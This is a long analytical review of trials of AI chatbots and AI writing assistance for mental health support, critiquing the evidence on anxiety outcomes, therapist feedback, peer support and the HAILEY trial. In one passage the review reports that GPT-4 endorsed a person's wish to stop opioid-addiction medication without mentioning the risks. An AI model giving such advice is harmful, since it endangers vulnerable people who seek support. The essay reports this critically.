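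The results look much better for students who began with clinical levels of anxiety. HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that 57.9% of them fell below the clinical threshold with Kai, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list. The gap between the groups is large, but these percentages probably exaggerate how many people felt substantially better, because someone who scores just above the threshold can cross it by improving a single point.

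The trial tested Kai against group therapy, so it does not show how Kai compares with individual therapy. A psychologist led each weekly 90-minute session for about 20 students, so each would have had four and a half minutes if everyone had spoken equally. The sessions followed a shared agenda, whereas Kai adapted to each student and was available when a student panicked the night before an exam. Students spent about 82 minutes a week with Kai or 77 in the group, but the time with Kai was all about their own problems. An individual therapist would also give each student their full attention.

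An older trial has the same limitation. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes a study in which the chatbot Woebot was non-inferior to a clinician-led group for depression, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin the researchers had set.

Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot, so independent replication matters. An assistant with no ties to the company randomised the students, and the analysts did not know which group was which. But the students knew which treatment they were getting and reported their own symptoms, so those disappointed not to get the chatbot may have rated their symptoms as worse.

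She told HCPLive that Kai offers "augmentation", not replacement. Yet the trial excluded students already in psychotherapy, so it tested Kai on its own rather than as an addition to therapy. Kai did, however, flag signs of acute distress to licensed clinicians, who could contact the student.

### Against students pretending to be AI

*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with human counsellors in a study of 90 young adults in China, most of them students with mild anxiety. For four weeks, one group had two one-hour text sessions a week with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5. A second group had the same number of sessions with psychology and psychiatry undergraduates who had trained for three months. The study led both groups to believe that they were talking to AI. A third group had no sessions.

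Anxiety fell by 1.93 points with the chatbot, 3.57 with the counsellors and 0.80 with no sessions. In the main analysis, neither treatment did significantly better than no sessions, but the human counsellors did among people who completed the study. Huang and colleagues say the smallest change that matters to patients is about three or four points, and only the counsellors' group improved that much.

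People also felt they had benefited more from the human counsellors, rating them 63.7 out of 75 compared with 53.97 for the chatbot. Everyone thought they were talking to AI, so beliefs about the source can't explain this difference. In interviews, participants often called the chatbot formulaic, although they complained even more often about how slowly the counsellors replied. However, GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the counsellors were also at a disadvantage, since imitating AI may have made them less warm.

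A serious problem with this trial is that the researchers drew its 90 participants from a larger project and set the criteria for including them after collecting that project's data. They say they set the criteria before looking at these participants' results. But selecting people afterwards can undo the balance that randomisation creates, for example if the criteria happen to keep the more motivated people in one group. The researchers also report conflicting dates. They say they fixed the criteria in April 2024, after data collection, but that the trial ran from August to October that year. The trial's results are better treated as a reason for another trial than as evidence that human counsellors are more effective.

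### Against therapists, with the source disguised

A Swedish trial tested whether it matters who writes feedback to patients and who patients believe wrote it. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, gave adults with an intense fear of social situations a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy. Patients in such courses read the material, face situations they fear and send in written homework. Someone who has asked a stranger for directions might report that he blushed and must have looked ridiculous. A therapist might write back to praise him for trying and ask what the stranger actually did. Writing this feedback takes a therapist about 20 minutes per patient each week, which limits how many people a service can treat.

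The researchers randomised 263 people to six groups of 43 to 45. Two groups got feedback from therapists and two got feedback written by AI. In each pair, the researchers told one group the true source of the feedback and the other group the false one. The fifth group took the course without feedback, and the sixth was on a waiting list. Ten of the 13 therapists were psychology students in their final term of clinical training, and the other three were licensed psychologists. OpenAI's models wrote the AI feedback, and a licensed psychologist reviewed each message before it went out.

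Before the trial, applicants rated how credible the treatment would be with AI feedback and with human feedback, and 74% gave a higher rating to human feedback. An earlier study suggested that such expectations would affect recovery. In that study, people with social anxiety who took the antidepressant escitalopram believing it was a placebo responded less than a third as often as those who knew what they were taking.

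The course reduced social anxiety. At the end, people in the five groups that took it scored 13.64 points lower than the waiting group on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 68. Neither the real source of the feedback nor the source it was labelled with had a detectable effect on symptoms or the therapeutic alliance.

This does not establish that AI feedback is as good as human feedback. Hlynsson and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, which works as follows:

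1. The researchers choose the largest disadvantage they would be willing to ignore. Here it was 0.30 standard deviations. One standard deviation was 11.07 points, so the margin was 3.32 points.
2. They estimate the difference between the treatments. People with AI feedback ended with anxiety scores 1.15 points higher than people with human feedback.
3. They calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data. It ran from 3.62 points in AI's favour to 5.91 points against it.
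4. They compare the unfavourable end of the interval with the margin. Since 5.91 is greater than 3.32, a disadvantage too large to ignore remains possible, and the test fails.

The interval also includes zero and a small advantage for AI, so the failed test does not show that AI is worse. A separate analysis estimated about a 79% chance that the difference was within the margin in either direction, a 17% chance that AI was meaningfully worse, and a 4% chance that it was meaningfully better.

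The trial stopped early, well short of the 480 participants planned, which widened the confidence interval. But the shortfall may not be the only reason the test failed. The width of a confidence interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so with 480 participants the interval would have extended about 3.5 points on either side of the estimate instead of 4.8. With the same estimate of 1.15, the upper end would have been about 4.7, still above the margin of 3.32. To bring it below the margin, the trial would have needed nearly five times as many participants as it had.

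Dropout was a further problem, as only 48 of the 88 people in each pair of groups answered the final questionnaire. Among those who did, the average final score was 28.2 with AI feedback and 24.2 with human feedback, a larger gap than the main estimate. The main analysis is probably more reliable because it also uses the weekly scores of people who later dropped out, but it relies on assumptions about how they fared. The team didn't register the trial publicly until April 2026, the month screening ended, so the registration doesn't show that they chose the margin before collecting data.

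### Did people believe what the researchers told them?

Many participants doubted the source label, which weakens the finding that it made no difference. At the end of the trial, participants rated who they thought had written their feedback, from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly a human).

| Real source | Source label | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 58.3 |
| AI | Human | 34.8 |
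| Human | AI | 30.4 |
| AI | AI | 22.3 |

The label shifted people's beliefs about the feedback's source by about 20 points, but those who got AI feedback labeled as human still tended to think it came from AI. All participants had agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them, so they had reason to be suspicious. The human label may have been more convincing in the experiments on single replies, where it made AI's words seem more empathic.

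The label may also matter less for this kind of message. Someone who has sent in an exercise may mostly want to know whether they did it properly, not whether a person cares. After the trial, the researchers offered to tell participants who had really written to them, and only about 20% wanted to know.

### If the feedback itself made no difference

More seriously, people who got feedback did no better than people who took the course alone. At the end, those with feedback averaged 26.2 on the anxiety questionnaire and those without it averaged 24.4. The estimated difference was 0.96 points against feedback, with a confidence interval from 4.69 points in its favour to 6.60 points against it.

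If human feedback added nothing in this trial, AI could match it by adding nothing too, so similar results would not show that AI is a good substitute for a therapist. But it would be rash to conclude that feedback is useless. Earlier research cited by Hlynsson and colleagues found human guidance slightly more effective than automated guidance. Also, only 20 of the 44 people without feedback completed the final questionnaire, and those 20 may have been the ones who were doing well.

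Therapists who believe that treatment works through another person's presence may find the strong results of the course alone more troubling than any effect of AI. These results suggest that some people with social anxiety can improve a great deal with hardly any relationship. This supports the strategy Grodniewicz and Hohol call deflation, which relies on techniques instead of imitating a relationship. The results provide little evidence about therapies in which the relationship is the main tool.

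### A reviewer who changed nothing

The psychologist who reviewed the AI feedback in the Swedish trial did not change any of the messages. The messages may have been good, since they dealt with set exercises and the researchers had instructed the model to match the style and clinical content of therapists' feedback. Or the psychologist may have got used to approving them. After many acceptable messages, a reviewer may read the next one less carefully and miss bad advice that is fluently written.

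The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. To do so, researchers could deliberately include some flawed messages, such as one that praises a patient for avoiding a party, and count how many the reviewer catches. Without such a test, a record of no changes is weak evidence of how well the review protected patients. The trial also excluded people at significant risk of suicide, so the reviewer probably saw few of the messages where a second opinion matters most.

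The psychologist changed nothing, so the results are evidence about the AI's own words, although Hlynsson and colleagues rightly warn against applying them to feedback that nobody checks. A reviewer who never edits may still be worth having as a safety check if one message in ten thousand is dangerous, but that doesn't make the feedback any more human. Therapists who told interviewers that they trusted AI while they kept a "hand on the wheel" might consider how often they would change what it wrote.

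Per Carlbring, one of the Swedish researchers, has received honoraria from OpenAI, whose models the trial used. The trial's inconclusive result gives no particular reason to suspect bias, but his tie is relevant to the paper's more optimistic conclusion that the barrier to AI support "may lie in expectations rather than in outcomes".

### Competence without outcomes

The boldest claim that AI can match therapists comes from Limbic, which sells AI for mental health care and describes itself as a venture-funded company. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, reports the study behind this claim. The 227 participants had a live session with a licensed therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model with Limbic's software, which adds clinical reasoning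 to the model's replies. Twenty-two clinicians then used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale to rate the skill shown in anonymous transcripts.

According to Limbic's summary, its software raised the models' scores by 43%, and 74.3% of sessions using it scored higher than the top 10% of human sessions. Clinicians also rated it above human therapists for empathy. Unlike Herbener and colleagues' raters, these clinicians did not know which sessions came from AI, and the human therapists worked in the same study.

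Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* reports that only six therapists took part and that each participant had a single text session. Six therapists are too few to represent the profession, and typing deprived them of the voice and facial expressions they normally rely on. The trial measured skill in that one session, not recovery over a course of treatment.

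Limbic also has data on recovery, but they are weaker. Among people using its app in ordinary life, 52% of those with the most exposure to the software's clinical reasoning recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. But nobody assigned these people to different amounts of exposure. The software does most during structured sessions, so people motivated enough to complete them would have had more exposure and might have recovered anyway. The company also ran a separate six-week randomised trial of its app. *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* reports that people engaged more with the app than with a workbook, but that the app was only "as safe and effective as digital workbooks".

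### Alliance with AI during treatment

People often report a good therapeutic alliance with AI. Therabot users rated theirs about as highly as patients rate their alliance with human therapists, and students rated Kai about as warm and competent as the human group therapists. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) reports an average alliance score of 3.64 out of 5 among 1,205 users within five days of installing the app. Some of the researchers worked for Wysa. An alliance that forms this quickly may be closer to a good first impression than to the bond between a client and therapist who have been through a difficult month together.

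Students who reported a better alliance with Kai used it more and improved more. As with human therapists, this doesn't show whether the alliance or the improvement came first. To try to find out, Hlynsson and colleagues compared ratings from successive phases of treatment. A stronger alliance predicted less anxiety in the next phase, but less anxiety did not predict a stronger alliance. This would be expected if alliance helps people recover. But the effect was small, and Hlynsson and colleagues say it would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran.

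The loneliest students wrote around 2,490 words a week to Kai, compared with 1,217 for the least lonely, and the benefit for anxiety was greater among lonelier students. Shoshani and colleagues think lonelier students improved more because they used Kai more. Therapists fear that isolated people will become dependent on chatbots, and heavy use would look much the same at first whether it was helping someone recover or replacing their friends.

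### Whether the trials test empathy

Most of these trials test a whole treatment, and empathic language is only one part of it. Kai's users also did breathing exercises, kept a journal and practised questioning their thoughts, so any improvement may have come from these exercises. None of the trials isolated the effect of empathic language by giving two groups the same exercises from the same chatbot, with empathic replies for one group and plain, polite ones for the other.

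The Swedish trial came closest to isolating the effect of empathy, because everyone who took the course got the same material and only the feedback varied. But feedback includes correction and encouragement as well as empathy, and the trial could not show that the feedback helped. So even if a trial proved that AI reduced symptoms as well as a therapist, it would not show whether the AI had replaced the therapist's empathy or made it unnecessary.

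### Who was left out

These trials mostly recruited people with mild or moderate problems and excluded those at greatest risk. They also ended soon after treatment.

| Trial | Main exclusions | Last assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Shoshani and colleagues | Psychosis, acute suicidality, severe psychiatric conditions, current psychotherapy or psychiatric medication | Three months after treatment |
| Hlynsson and colleagues | Significant suicide risk, severe depression, other psychological treatment | End of the nine-week course |
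| Huang and colleagues | Any history of diagnosed mental illness, current treatment | End of the four weeks |
| Kuta and colleagues | Current treatment for a psychiatric condition | End of the three weeks |

Excluding people in danger is ethically sensible, but it means the results don't apply to them. The short follow-up is a problem for everyone else, because anxiety and depression often return. The Israeli trial had the longest follow-up. Kai's advantage in reducing anxiety remained after three months, though more than a third of the students had dropped out by then.

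The trials are also too small to detect rare harms. Kuta and colleagues recorded no safety incidents among 104 people assigned to a chatbot. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100. This is little reassurance about apps that anyone can download, including people excluded from these trials.

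## The argument that peer support is a safer place for AI assistance

The clinical trials put AI in the therapist's place. Sharma and colleagues make a more modest case, for AI that assists volunteers. Their reasons are scattered through the paper and amount to an argument with six premises:

1. Untrained supporters find it hard to write empathic replies.
2. There are too few professionals to help everyone who needs it.
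3. A person stays in the conversation and can refuse each suggestion.
4. Peer supporters don't deliver treatment.
5. Software can filter out dangerous cases, and the service can pass them to therapists.
6. The supporters who struggle most gain most from AI's help.
7. Therefore it is feasible to give untrained supporters AI help in peer support, which is a relatively low-risk setting.

### Facts and values in the argument

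Most of these premises are empirical. The shortage of professionals is well established. Difficulty with writing is less common than the argument suggests, and only 91 of the 300 volunteers in the trial reported it. The claim that these 91 gained most is about how empathic their replies sounded, and it comes from an analysis the researchers ran after the trial.

The argument that AI assistance is safer in peer support because peer supporters don't deliver treatment rests partly on a moral assumption. A volunteer on TalkLife doesn't diagnose anyone, but this supports the conclusion only if we owe less care to a stranger we are comforting than a therapist owes a client. That is plausible for an unpaid volunteer, but less so for the company that installs the software, because its choice affects everyone who posts.

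Bad advice can also be dangerous even if no one calls it treatment. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), which examines AI-generated support in online health communities, describes a person who wanted to stop taking medication for opioid addiction. GPT-4 endorsed the decision without mentioning the risks. A volunteer who passed on that reply might have helped end the person's treatment.

To conclude that a service should offer assistance, not just that it could, we would also have to accept that a benefit to many support seekers can justify a small risk to a few, who may never have agreed to it.

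The argument assumes that therapists are scarce, but it also relies on one being available when needed. If a filter catches a post about suicide at two in the morning and no therapist is free, the software has avoided making a mistake, but the person who wrote the post is no better off.

### What "lower risk" means

Sharma and colleagues describe peer support as "relatively lower-risk", yet in the same paper they call mental health care "high-stakes" ("high-risk" in an earlier version). Both descriptions can be true, since peer support could be less dangerous than therapy and still be dangerous. But the paper cites the high stakes to argue that AI should not replace people, and the lower risk to argue that untrained people can use it. If a human check makes AI acceptable in a dangerous setting, the quality of that check matters at least as much as the setting.

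The paper also uses "lower risk" to explain why HAILEY assists supporters and not people in crisis. Supporters are likely to be in less danger, but if HAILEY suggests a callous sentence and the supporter accepts it, the seeker is the one who reads it and is harmed.

Much of the trial's safety came from the choice of posts. The researchers removed posts about suicide and self-harm by searching for text such as "commit suicide" and "cut", and the volunteers answered old posts outside the TalkLife platform. A peer-support service without this filter and experimental setting would carry more risk.

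The filter was a crude list of phrases. A search for any text containing "cut" also removes a post about a haircut, and misses someone who writes that she has given her dog away because she won't be needing it. Volunteers could also flag anything that seemed wrong, and they flagged 1.6% of 1,390 posts and 2.9% of 1,939 responses from HAILEY. Most of these were merely unclear or irrelevant, and only six needed further attention. In one, the writer had put spaces between the letters of "cut" to get past filters. There may have been more, because a volunteer who doesn't recognise a harmful suggestion won't flag it. A current language model would probably catch more dangerous posts than the list did, though it would still miss some.

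Other tools don't have this protection. In *PeerPen*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to answer real posts, some of them about suicide, using a tool with models trained on r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. One participant thought the tool would help in risky situations, when even a moderator might panic. Five others were uncomfortable using AI for such heavy posts. If supporters most want help when they are afraid of saying the wrong thing, they will want it in the cases where HAILEY's filter would switch it off.

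### Three factors in the expected harm

The risk depends on how often the seeker is in danger, how often the AI's suggestion is bad, and how often the supporter sends a bad suggestion. Multiplying these three rates gives the share of exchanges in which someone in danger receives a harmful message suggested by the AI. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Trained clinicians | Untrained supporters |
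|---|---|---|
| Seeker is in danger | 10% | 2% |
| Suggestion is bad | 1% | 1% |
| Helper sends the bad suggestion | 10% | 50% |
| Harmful messages per 1,000 exchanges | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For the clinicians, the calculation is 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1, or one harmful message in 10,000 exchanges. The untrained supporters meet people in danger one-fifth as often, but they are five times as likely to send a bad suggestion, so their weaker checking cancels out the lower stakes and the rate of harmful messages is the same.

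Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people who post are in danger, the same share as among the clinicians' clients, and that the filter catches 80 of them. Of the 920 people who remain, 20 are in danger, or about 2%. The filter would then account for the whole difference between the two groups, and clinicians could use one too.

This formula leaves out three things. AI may give bad suggestions more often when people are in danger, because a veiled hint at suicide is harder to answer than a complaint about a boss. Bad suggestions can also hurt people who are not in danger, though usually less severely. The table also counts only the harm AI adds, not the harm it may prevent. Suppose unaided volunteers write something harmful in 3% of their replies to people in danger, and AI would prevent a third of these. With 20 people in danger per 1,000 exchanges, AI would prevent 0.2 harmful messages and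 add 0.1, so the service would be safer even if volunteers sent half of the AI's bad suggestions.

There is little good evidence on the real values. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues used an AI checker to examine 1,570 draft replies to patients at Stanford's hospitals and clinics (*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, 2025). The checker found at least one error in 307 of them, about 20%. Many of the errors, such as ambiguous instructions, were probably not dangerous, and the checker identified exactly the same errors as a doctor in only half of the 100 drafts that both reviewed. Still, the invented figure of 1% may be optimistic.

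### Can untrained people catch bad suggestions?

The volunteers who most need AI's help may be the least able to check it, but people with far more training also often fail to reject bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

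Experience helped the radiologists, but by much less than assumed in the table. If clinicians sent 55% of bad suggestions and untrained supporters sent 80%, with the other invented figures unchanged, clinicians would send 0.55 harmful messages per 1,000 exchanges and supporters 0.16. Peer support would then be safer, even though supporters would catch a smaller share of bad suggestions. But the radiologists' results may not apply to peer supporters, because rating a scan is very different from judging a sentence, and even an inexperienced radiologist is a doctor, whereas a volunteer may have had no training.

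Beginners who edit AI drafts can improve them and still leave mistakes in. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied people correcting audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what is happening on screen. One participant describing the film *Tangled* added that a character was hiding, but left her as "the woman" instead of naming her as Rapunzel, the heroine. A volunteer might likewise fix an awkward phrase in a suggested reply without noticing that the reply addresses the wrong worry.

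Having some training doesn't solve the problem either. Sim, Lee and Choo (2025), in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, had 12 trained peer supporters in Singapore chat with a simulated client while AI offered suggestions. Six mental health professionals then reviewed the recordings. They noticed that the supporters missed signs of distress and gave advice too early. In one chat, the client spoke of wanting to "escape from all these", which might have signalled danger and called for more questions. One professional warned that novices might adopt AI's suggestions uncritically.

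However, the professionals also thought that some of the AI's suggestions were better than what the supporters wrote. This is a good reason not to reject assistance just because supporters check it badly. Without AI, the same person would still answer the message, using the same judgement.

The tool's design may also affect how well supporters check its suggestions. HAILEY is meant to edit a reply the supporter has already begun, so she has usually had to think about the post first. But it also works when the text box is empty, and a supporter who starts there has no draft of her own to compare with the suggestion.

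### Authenticity and lived experience

HAILEY could also suggest "I know how difficult things can be at work" as a reply to the seeker whose job is becoming more stressful. This would be true and probably comforting from a supporter who once left a job because of stress, but a lie from a student who has never had a job. One volunteer in the trial complained that the suggestions would "consistently assume I've been through the same thing". This fault is more serious in peer support than in therapy, because seekers often come to peer support for shared experience.

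Supporters can delete sentences in which AI claims experiences on their behalf, and developers could stop AI from writing them. Borrowed words that are true are harder to object to, since someone who copies a line from a condolence card may mean it. Kim and colleagues found that whether people felt a reply was their own depended not only on how much of the text AI had supplied, but also on whether they had decided what to say and kept control of how to say it.

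Yet one participant in the PeerPen study worried that producing a reply so easily "almost detaches someone" from what the other person is feeling. Looking for the right words makes a supporter think about the seeker. If AI shortens that search, the supporter may spend less time thinking about the seeker, even when the suggested words are sincere.

AI might also make peers sound like therapists. Sim and colleagues point out that tools for peer supporters usually follow professional standards. They add that peers may normally show care in ways the professionals criticised, such as giving practical advice or talking about themselves. Some people would much rather read "I was sacked last year, and ringing my old manager helped" than "That sounds really hard", even though the first might score lower for empathy.

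### Should support seekers know?

*Follow the Rules (or Not)* warns that seekers may think a reply comes from someone like them when AI generated it. When AI only helps a peer supporter write the reply, they are partly right, since a person has presumably read the post and chosen to answer. Whether it is deceptive not to disclose the AI's help depends on how much it contributed and whether the seeker would take the message differently if she knew. Many people would mind learning that AI wrote the sentence that moved them, though few would mind if it had only corrected the spelling.

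Discovering that a reply came from AI could harm the person who received it. A moderator of an online community told Kim and colleagues that a suicidal person who learned this might conclude that the supporter couldn't "even be bothered" to write one. But disclosure also has a drawback, because people find a reply less empathic when they believe or suspect that AI was involved. A service that stays silent for this reason is withholding information because its users would care about it, which makes the silence harder to defend.

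A general notice that volunteers may use AI would inform people without labelling individual replies. However, it could also make readers doubt replies that volunteers wrote alone, which Kim and colleagues call "authorship spillover". Some of this doubt is arising anyway. Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, report that clients of a crisis helpline in India suspected AI in 0.8% of conversations where counsellors had no help from it in June 2024, and in 2.6% in March 2025. Since people may doubt that a human wrote to them even when a service says nothing about AI, an honest notice may reduce trust less than it seems.

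### A step towards replacement?

Critics may accept AI assistance but fear that it will lead to replacement. Each time a volunteer accepts or rewrites a suggestion, the service could record the choice and use it to train a model that needs less correction. Once volunteers approve nearly every suggestion, its managers might see little reason to make seekers wait for a volunteer.

Clinicians worry about being replaced to save wages, but that motive is weaker on TalkLife because its volunteers are unpaid. Replacing them with AI would still let a service respond faster and at any hour, and it would no longer have to recruit and moderate volunteers.

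There are some signs of movement toward replacement. HAILEY offers to insert or replace sentences, while PeerPen and the Indian helpline's software also have a button that writes a whole reply. In Sim and colleagues' study, one peer supporter proposed letting AI take over the conversation for a while so that supporters could have a break. This humane suggestion shows how replacement could begin without anyone intending it. But three tools from different research teams don't establish a trend, and a service could choose to stop at assistance.

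Pham and colleagues argue that human involvement may be needed permanently, not just until care can be automated, because clients want a person. Of the clients at the helpline who suspected AI, 21.5% explicitly said they preferred a human. This preference gives a service a reason to keep its volunteers, but only about a fifth of these clients expressed it, and it may not outweigh the appeal of instant replies. Refusing to give volunteers AI assistance would not prevent replacement, since anyone dissatisfied with TalkLife can already use a chatbot.

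### Should AI assist trained clinicians first?

The opposing view is that AI should help professionals before volunteers. A clinician can draw on more knowledge to judge a suggestion, is accountable to a regulator, and usually sees the client again. The calculation of expected harm leaves out the chance to correct a clumsy message at a later meeting.

The Indian helpline comes fairly close to this approach. Its counsellors include volunteers, but 82% of those who answered a survey had a postgraduate degree in psychology. The counsellors substantially rewrote the AI's draft in 29.5% of 94,209 messages. Most commonly, they removed a question (55% of the rewritten messages) or an expression of empathy (33.5%). They added empathy in only 7.5%. An untrained volunteer who had heard that the tool makes replies more empathic might well have kept the expressions of empathy that the counsellors removed.

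This shows that trained people do change what AI writes, but not how often they miss something harmful. The other 70.5% of messages include both drafts counsellors rejected and drafts they sent almost unchanged, and Pham and colleagues don't separate the two.

Experience can help people recognise when AI's advice doesn't fit. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) reports that experienced participants sometimes rejected the AI's advice as wrong for high-risk cases, where empathy without attention to safety could be dangerous. But beginners aren't always more trusting. At the helpline, 45% of counsellors with less than six months' experience agreed that the software helped to keep clients safe, compared with 86% of those with more than three years' experience. Only 56 counsellors answered the survey, so the difference may not be reliable.

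Professional training doesn't guarantee that clinicians will check AI output well either. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which a language model biased doctors' diagnoses even when it was wrong. Clinicians also see people in greater danger, so each AI mistake they miss may do more harm. Giving clinicians AI first would do little for people who can't get an appointment, unless it saved them enough time to see more clients.

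Clinicians may benefit more from help interpreting messages than from help sounding kind. *CAIA in Practice* (2026) reports on a field test of AI for counsellors who work by email. The counsellors used its interpretations most, but errors quickly undermined their trust. Even an experienced counsellor might welcome a second reading of a long, confusing message. A volunteer might need that help more, but would be less able to tell whether the interpretation was right.

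The choice between the two views therefore depends largely on whether clinicians are better enough at rejecting bad suggestions to offset the greater danger their clients are in. None of these studies gave clinicians and untrained volunteers the same bad suggestions and counted how many each group sent.

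## Trials of AI help for untrained supporters

Volunteers' ability to catch bad suggestions matters little unless the good ones improve their replies. The main evidence that they do comes from the TalkLife trial of HAILEY, which offers help while a supporter is writing. More recent experiments have tested AI that coaches people between conversations and then lets them respond on their own.

### How HAILEY edits a reply

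A language model called PARTNER generates HAILEY's suggestions. Sharma and colleagues built PARTNER on GPT-2, a 2019 model far weaker than those behind today's chatbots. When a supporter asks for help with a draft reply, PARTNER uses the post and the draft to generate new sentences and selects where each should go. In the example of the stressful job, it replaced "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and added a question about talking to the boss. The supporter can ask for different suggestions, or for more help after editing.

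PARTNER learned to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn higher scores, called rewards. Its actions were edits to replies, and it trained on 3.2 million pairs of posts and replies. It earned rewards for making a reply more empathic while keeping it fluent, coherent, varied and specific to the post.

A classifier scored empathy from 0 to 6 by detecting emotional reactions ("I feel sorry for you"), interpretations of what the seeker is going through ("This must be terrifying") and questions that explore it ("Are you feeling alone right now?"). Earlier research had linked higher scores to more "likes" from seekers, but PARTNER's reward did not depend on whether anyone felt better. The suggestion about the boss may have scored well simply because it is a question.

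### What the TalkLife trial found

Between April and September 2021, TalkLife users who had just answered someone's post saw a pop-up inviting them to join the trial. Of the 300 who completed it, 139 had been randomly assigned to write with HAILEY and 161 without it. Everyone first read a page of basic training on empathy, with examples, and then answered ten old posts. Another 50 TalkLife users compared 1,390 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, one written with the AI and the other without.

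These raters found the AI-assisted reply more empathic in 46.9% of pairs, the unaided reply more empathic in 37.4%, and the two equal in the rest. Excluding ties, AI-assisted replies were rated more empathic about 56% of the time. The classifier's average score rose from 1.48 without AI to 1.77 with it. The paper emphasises this 19.6% increase, but the difference is only 0.29 points on a seven-step scale, or 0.24 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small.

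Replies written with HAILEY averaged 22.4 words, compared with 32.1 without it. Extra length therefore can't explain the result, although it might explain how people rate a chatbot's long answers.

The classifier's score is less trustworthy than the raters' preferences, because PARTNER was trained on that same score. Sharma and colleagues make this point about replies written entirely by PARTNER, but it also applies to replies that include its sentences.

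A side experiment shows that the score can be misleading. Thirty extra participants saw the classifier's scores for their drafts instead of suggested sentences. Their final replies averaged 2.24, compared with 1.77 for people who got suggestions. Yet human raters preferred these replies 37.9% of the time, compared with 47.8% for replies written with suggestions. The participants had apparently learned to raise their scores without sounding more empathic to readers.

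The researchers also analyzed the 3,000 replies as if each came from a different person, although each participant wrote ten. Replies from the same person tend to be similar, so the data contain less information than 3,000 independent replies would. The overall difference is clear enough that it would probably remain statistically significant under a stricter test, but differences between subgroups might not. The researchers also discarded the data of anyone who quit early, which could unbalance the groups if HAILEY affected who finished.

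The instructions in the HAILEY trial may also have made the tool look more useful. Sharma and colleagues "strongly recommended" that participants always check the suggestions and use any that made a reply more empathic. Volunteers outside a trial might ignore the tool more often.

However, the training may have made HAILEY look less useful than it would be on TalkLife, where supporters are rarely trained. The replies that participants wrote without HAILEY scored higher than the replies TalkLife users had originally given to the same posts (1.48 against 1.11). Sharma and colleagues infer that the average user might gain more from HAILEY than their participants did.

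But that difference of 0.37 points is larger than the 0.29 points that HAILEY added. It may come from the training, from a text box that asked for an empathic reply, or from the kind of person who volunteers for a study. If the training and the text box account for much of it, TalkLife could get a similar benefit by giving supporters a page of advice and rewording its text box. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

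The people who wrote the posts, some of them up to nine years earlier, never saw the new replies, so the trial couldn't show whether a support seeker would feel more understood, let alone recover.

### Who gained most

HAILEY seemed to help participants most if they found writing the replies challenging. Among the 91 who said at the end of the trial that they had, the average empathy score was 1.25 without AI and 1.74 with it, a gain of 38.9%. Among the other 209, it was 1.60 without AI and 1.79 with it.

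These figures need caution because the researchers asked about difficulty after people had used HAILEY, which may have changed their answers. Suppose 50 people in each group would struggle to write alone. Without AI, all 50 report difficulty. With AI, 20 of them report no difficulty because HAILEY made writing easy, which leaves 30. If those 20 were the weakest writers, the remaining 30 would score well even if HAILEY had done nothing for them, and the gain would look too large. If the 20 were the people HAILEY helped most, the gain would look too small.

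Participants were asked about their experience with peer support before they began writing, so their answers are firmer evidence. The 95 people who were new to peer support also gained more than the rest.

| Group | When the researchers asked | Gain in empathy score | How often raters preferred the AI-assisted reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found writing hard | After the trial | 38.9% | 49.1% |
| Did not find it hard | After the trial | 11.9% | 44.6% |
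| New to peer support | Before writing | 33.7% | 51.8% |
| Had some experience | Before writing | 12.5% | 43.7% |

Thirty-seven of the new supporters also belonged to the group that found writing hard, so the results for the two groups aren't fully independent. The researchers also ran both comparisons after the trial. It is still plausible that beginners gain more, because a sentence such as "It must be a real struggle!" adds little to a reply that already acknowledges the seeker's feelings.

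With HAILEY, people who found writing hard scored almost as well as people who did not. They may have learned something, or both groups may only have been inserting sentences from the same source. Switching HAILEY off for the last few posts would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

### How supporters used the suggestions

Sharma and colleagues identified a clear pattern of use for 116 of the 139 people who had HAILEY. Of these, 26 never asked for help, 7 asked once, 65 asked often and 18 asked for every post. Among the 65 who asked often, 42 mostly clicked to accept suggestions, 12 took ideas from them and wrote their own versions, and 11 used none of them.

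Only three people always asked for help and always used what they got. Sharma and colleagues conclude that participants did not rely on AI excessively, but excessive reliance depends on whether people evaluate the suggestions rather than how often they ask for them. Someone who asks about only half the posts still relies on AI too much if they accept every suggestion without thinking. Sessions also averaged only about 20 minutes, which is too short for a habit to form.

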